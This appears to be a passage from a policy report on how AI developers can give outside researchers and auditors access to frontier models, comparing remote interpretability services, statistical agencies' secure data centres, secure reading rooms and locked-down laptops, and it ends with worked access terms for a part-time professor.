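Outsiders can help a developer a lot without seeing a model's internals, as the testers did at Anthropic and OpenAI. But nobody knows whether this kind of access is enough, because nobody can count the flaws the testers missed. A developer could reasonably start with unprotected versions and filter scores, which are fairly easy to provide, and give access to internals for projects that cannot work without them.

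### Interfaces to a model's internals

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service led by Northeastern University, shows how such an interface can work. The US National Science Foundation awarded it $9 million, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NDIF serves only open models, whose weights anyone can download. They include Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights.

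*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains the method. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer with a free software library called NNsight, which turns it into a list of operations and marks where in the model each should happen. NDIF receives the list, runs the model, carries out the operations along the way, and sends back only the values the researcher asked to save. In one example, the researcher raises the activity of three neurons in a small Llama model, which then completes "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". Several people can experiment on the same running copy at once, which spreads the cost.

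Few university groups could run such large models themselves, because a model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips just to load. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a standard knowledge test. Much better open models were available by then, so a lack of computing power and engineering was probably part of the obstacle. NDIF's *The Fabric* offers the service free to researchers and teachers who have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one.

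A developer would need to restrict NDIF's software before using it with a secret model. NNsight is designed to let researchers do anything they could do with a model on their own machine, including changing its weights and saving almost any of its internal values. This is harmless when anyone can download the model. For a closed model, the developer would have to block requests for the weights, limit how much data each person takes away and stop users from seeing each other's experiments. NDIF is good evidence that remote interpretability research is practical, but it has never had to protect a secret model from the people using the service.

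Companies already sell fine-tuning through an interface. Microsoft, for example, has let customers fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o on its Azure cloud service. The customer uploads examples, and the altered model stays on Microsoft's servers. Researchers who test safeguards this way usually can't choose their own training objective or see which weights changed, so they may learn that a safeguard failed without learning why. A malicious user can also exploit the examples that removed the safeguard if researchers store them carelessly.

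### What statistical agencies do with confidential records

Statistical agencies have faced a similar problem for decades. Economists want to study individual tax, wage or health records that the agencies have promised to keep confidential. The payroll study of AI researchers by Akcigit and colleagues, for example, used confidential US Census Bureau data.

The Census Bureau and other US agencies share a network of more than 30 secure data centres, many of them at universities. Researchers submit a proposal explaining why their project needs confidential data, and approval can take many months. They then go through a background check and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Breaking the oath can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Foreign citizens can apply if they have lived in the United States for three of the past five years.

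At the centre, the researcher works on a terminal connected to the agency's servers and cannot download the records. Before any results leave, agency staff check that nobody could use them to identify a person or company. They may refuse a table if one of its cells describes only two firms. Britain's Office for National Statistics uses a similar system and requires researchers to take training and pass a test before it accredits them. It judges requests by the "five safes": safe people, projects, settings, data and outputs.

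There appears to be no public count of breaches across these centres. Serious breaches may be rare, but agencies may also miss some or deal with them privately. The centres show that thousands of academics will accept vetting, delays and checks on their results when the data are valuable enough. But their record is not evidence of how well the same controls would protect a frontier model from a foreign intelligence service, which has much less reason to steal wage records.

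A simple limit on file size stops most attempts to copy model weights out with research results. Personal data is harder to protect, because one line of a table can expose a person's income. But statisticians have well-tested rules for deciding whether a table is safe, and nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether a chart of activations reveals a valuable training method. A developer would need its own researchers to check the results, and they might have an interest in delaying a competitor's paper or an embarrassing one.

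Cryptographic tools might eventually let an outsider run a test without seeing the model and without the developer seeing the test. Charnock and colleagues say these tools need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large models. Some also require all parties to be online at the same time, which is inconvenient for long experiments.

### Secure rooms and locked-down laptops

After the Mistral and LLaMA leaks, Volkov and colleagues proposed that auditors work in secure reading rooms like those used for classified documents. Visitors hand over their phones, guards watch the entrance, and staff regularly search the room for hidden devices. Inside, an auditor could have full access to a model, including its gradients.

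A cheaper option is a laptop that connects only to the developer's research system and has no working ports for drives, printers or screens. The user can still photograph the display. If a hidden camera captured a new 5,000-character page, about 5 kilobytes, every second, photographing a two-terabyte model would take almost 13 years without a break, even if the system displayed raw weights. A compressed copy one-tenth the size would take about 15 months. But documents as long as Linwei Ding's 14,000 pages would take less than four hours. Limiting users to a screen therefore protects weights much better than documents, so the laptop should not have access to the developer's internal library.

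The biggest drawback may be lost working time. Volkov and colleagues leave it to later research whether a secure room would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20%, by half or by a factor of ten. Anyone who lives far from the developer would also lose time to travel. Volkov and colleagues suggest building rooms near universities and AI companies, which would also help academics, but each room would then need a secure connection to the developer's computers.

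*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting part of an audit team see the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement, while the rest of the team works from less sensitive information. This keeps the number of new insiders small, but the others must trust what those few colleagues tell them.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be fully independent of the company, with a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor. By that standard, a professor whom the developer pays can do valuable research there but cannot serve as its independent auditor, however good the professor's access is.

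### A professor who works at a developer on Fridays

Suppose a professor of interpretability spends every Friday at a frontier developer and supervises four doctoral students at a university. One student lives on a scholarship from a foreign government. The professor wants to find out how an unreleased model represents false statements, and the students want to write about it in their theses. The table gives one reasonable set of terms, with illustrative time limits.

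| Term | The professor | The students |
|---|---|---|
| Access tier | Reads and alters activations of the unreleased model; may fine-tune it on the developer's servers; cannot copy weights | Query released models; study the internals of open ones |
| Disclosure | Reports all outside roles, grants and company shares, with changes inside 30 days | Report funding and its conditions only if they apply to visit the developer |
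| Vetting | Identity, references and outside interests, with a yearly review | None for public models; the professor's checks for a visit |
| Workspace | A company computer that stays on the premises | The university |
| Publication review | The developer has 30 days to object, on security grounds only | None for work on public models |
| Exit | Accounts close on the last day; the developer reviews recent data transfers; confidentiality continues | The same terms after a visit |

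The professor needs activations because the research question is about the model's internals. The project doesn't require moving the weights, so the professor should not be one of the few people who can move them, even if colleagues are. The SL5 standard limits second jobs, so a company that followed it might also have to approve the university post in writing.

Most useful results in this field are small. The model from the earlier example has 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer, so its raw activations take up 2 megabytes per token. If the developer let the professor take away 100 megabytes a week, that would cover only 50 tokens. But a probe, a simple formula that uses one layer's activations to predict whether a statement is false, contains about 10,000 numbers and takes up 20 kilobytes, so probes for all 100 layers would fit into 2 megabytes. The professor can analyse millions of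 tokens on the developer's machines and leave with the probes and a few charts, which a reviewer can check in an afternoon.

The scholarship should not automatically count against the foreign-funded student. If the sponsor wants only a yearly progress report and a copy of the finished thesis, the student can apply for a visit on the same terms as the others. If the contract requires the student to hand over unpublished results or hide the arrangement, the student should work only with public models. The developer should ask every student the same questions about funding, including the three with domestic grants, because one of those grants might come from a competitor. Export law may require a further check for any student who is not a US person, regardless of funding.

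Publication review needs a deadline and a short list of permitted objections. Without a deadline, the developer could suppress an unfavourable result by never answering. If the professor disputes an objection, an independent reviewer could decide within another 30 days. No student's thesis should depend on a chapter that the developer can block. The exit terms should let papers already under review go ahead on the same schedule, so that the professor doesn't have to stay to get them published.

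Under these terms, the students cannot test their ideas on the unreleased model, and other laboratories cannot repeat the professor's results until the model becomes available. Progress is also slower. Ten experiments that each depend on the last would take ten weeks at one every Friday, compared with two weeks at one every working day. The professor can save some time by leaving long experiments to run between visits, but has to wait a week to follow up an unexpected result on Friday evening.

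The group can recover part of the loss by developing its methods together on open models, just as NDIF's users test code on a small model before running it on a large one. The professor then runs the finished code on the closed model. The students learn the whole method and can publish it, and the developer reviews only the last step. The students still can't work on methods that succeed only on the newest models.

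The terms don't stop the professor from remembering which training methods worked and unknowingly letting that shape the advice they give students. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the professor out of meetings on unrelated projects and explaining clearly which subjects are confidential. If the remaining risk is too great, the developer shouldn't hire part-time professors for the project.
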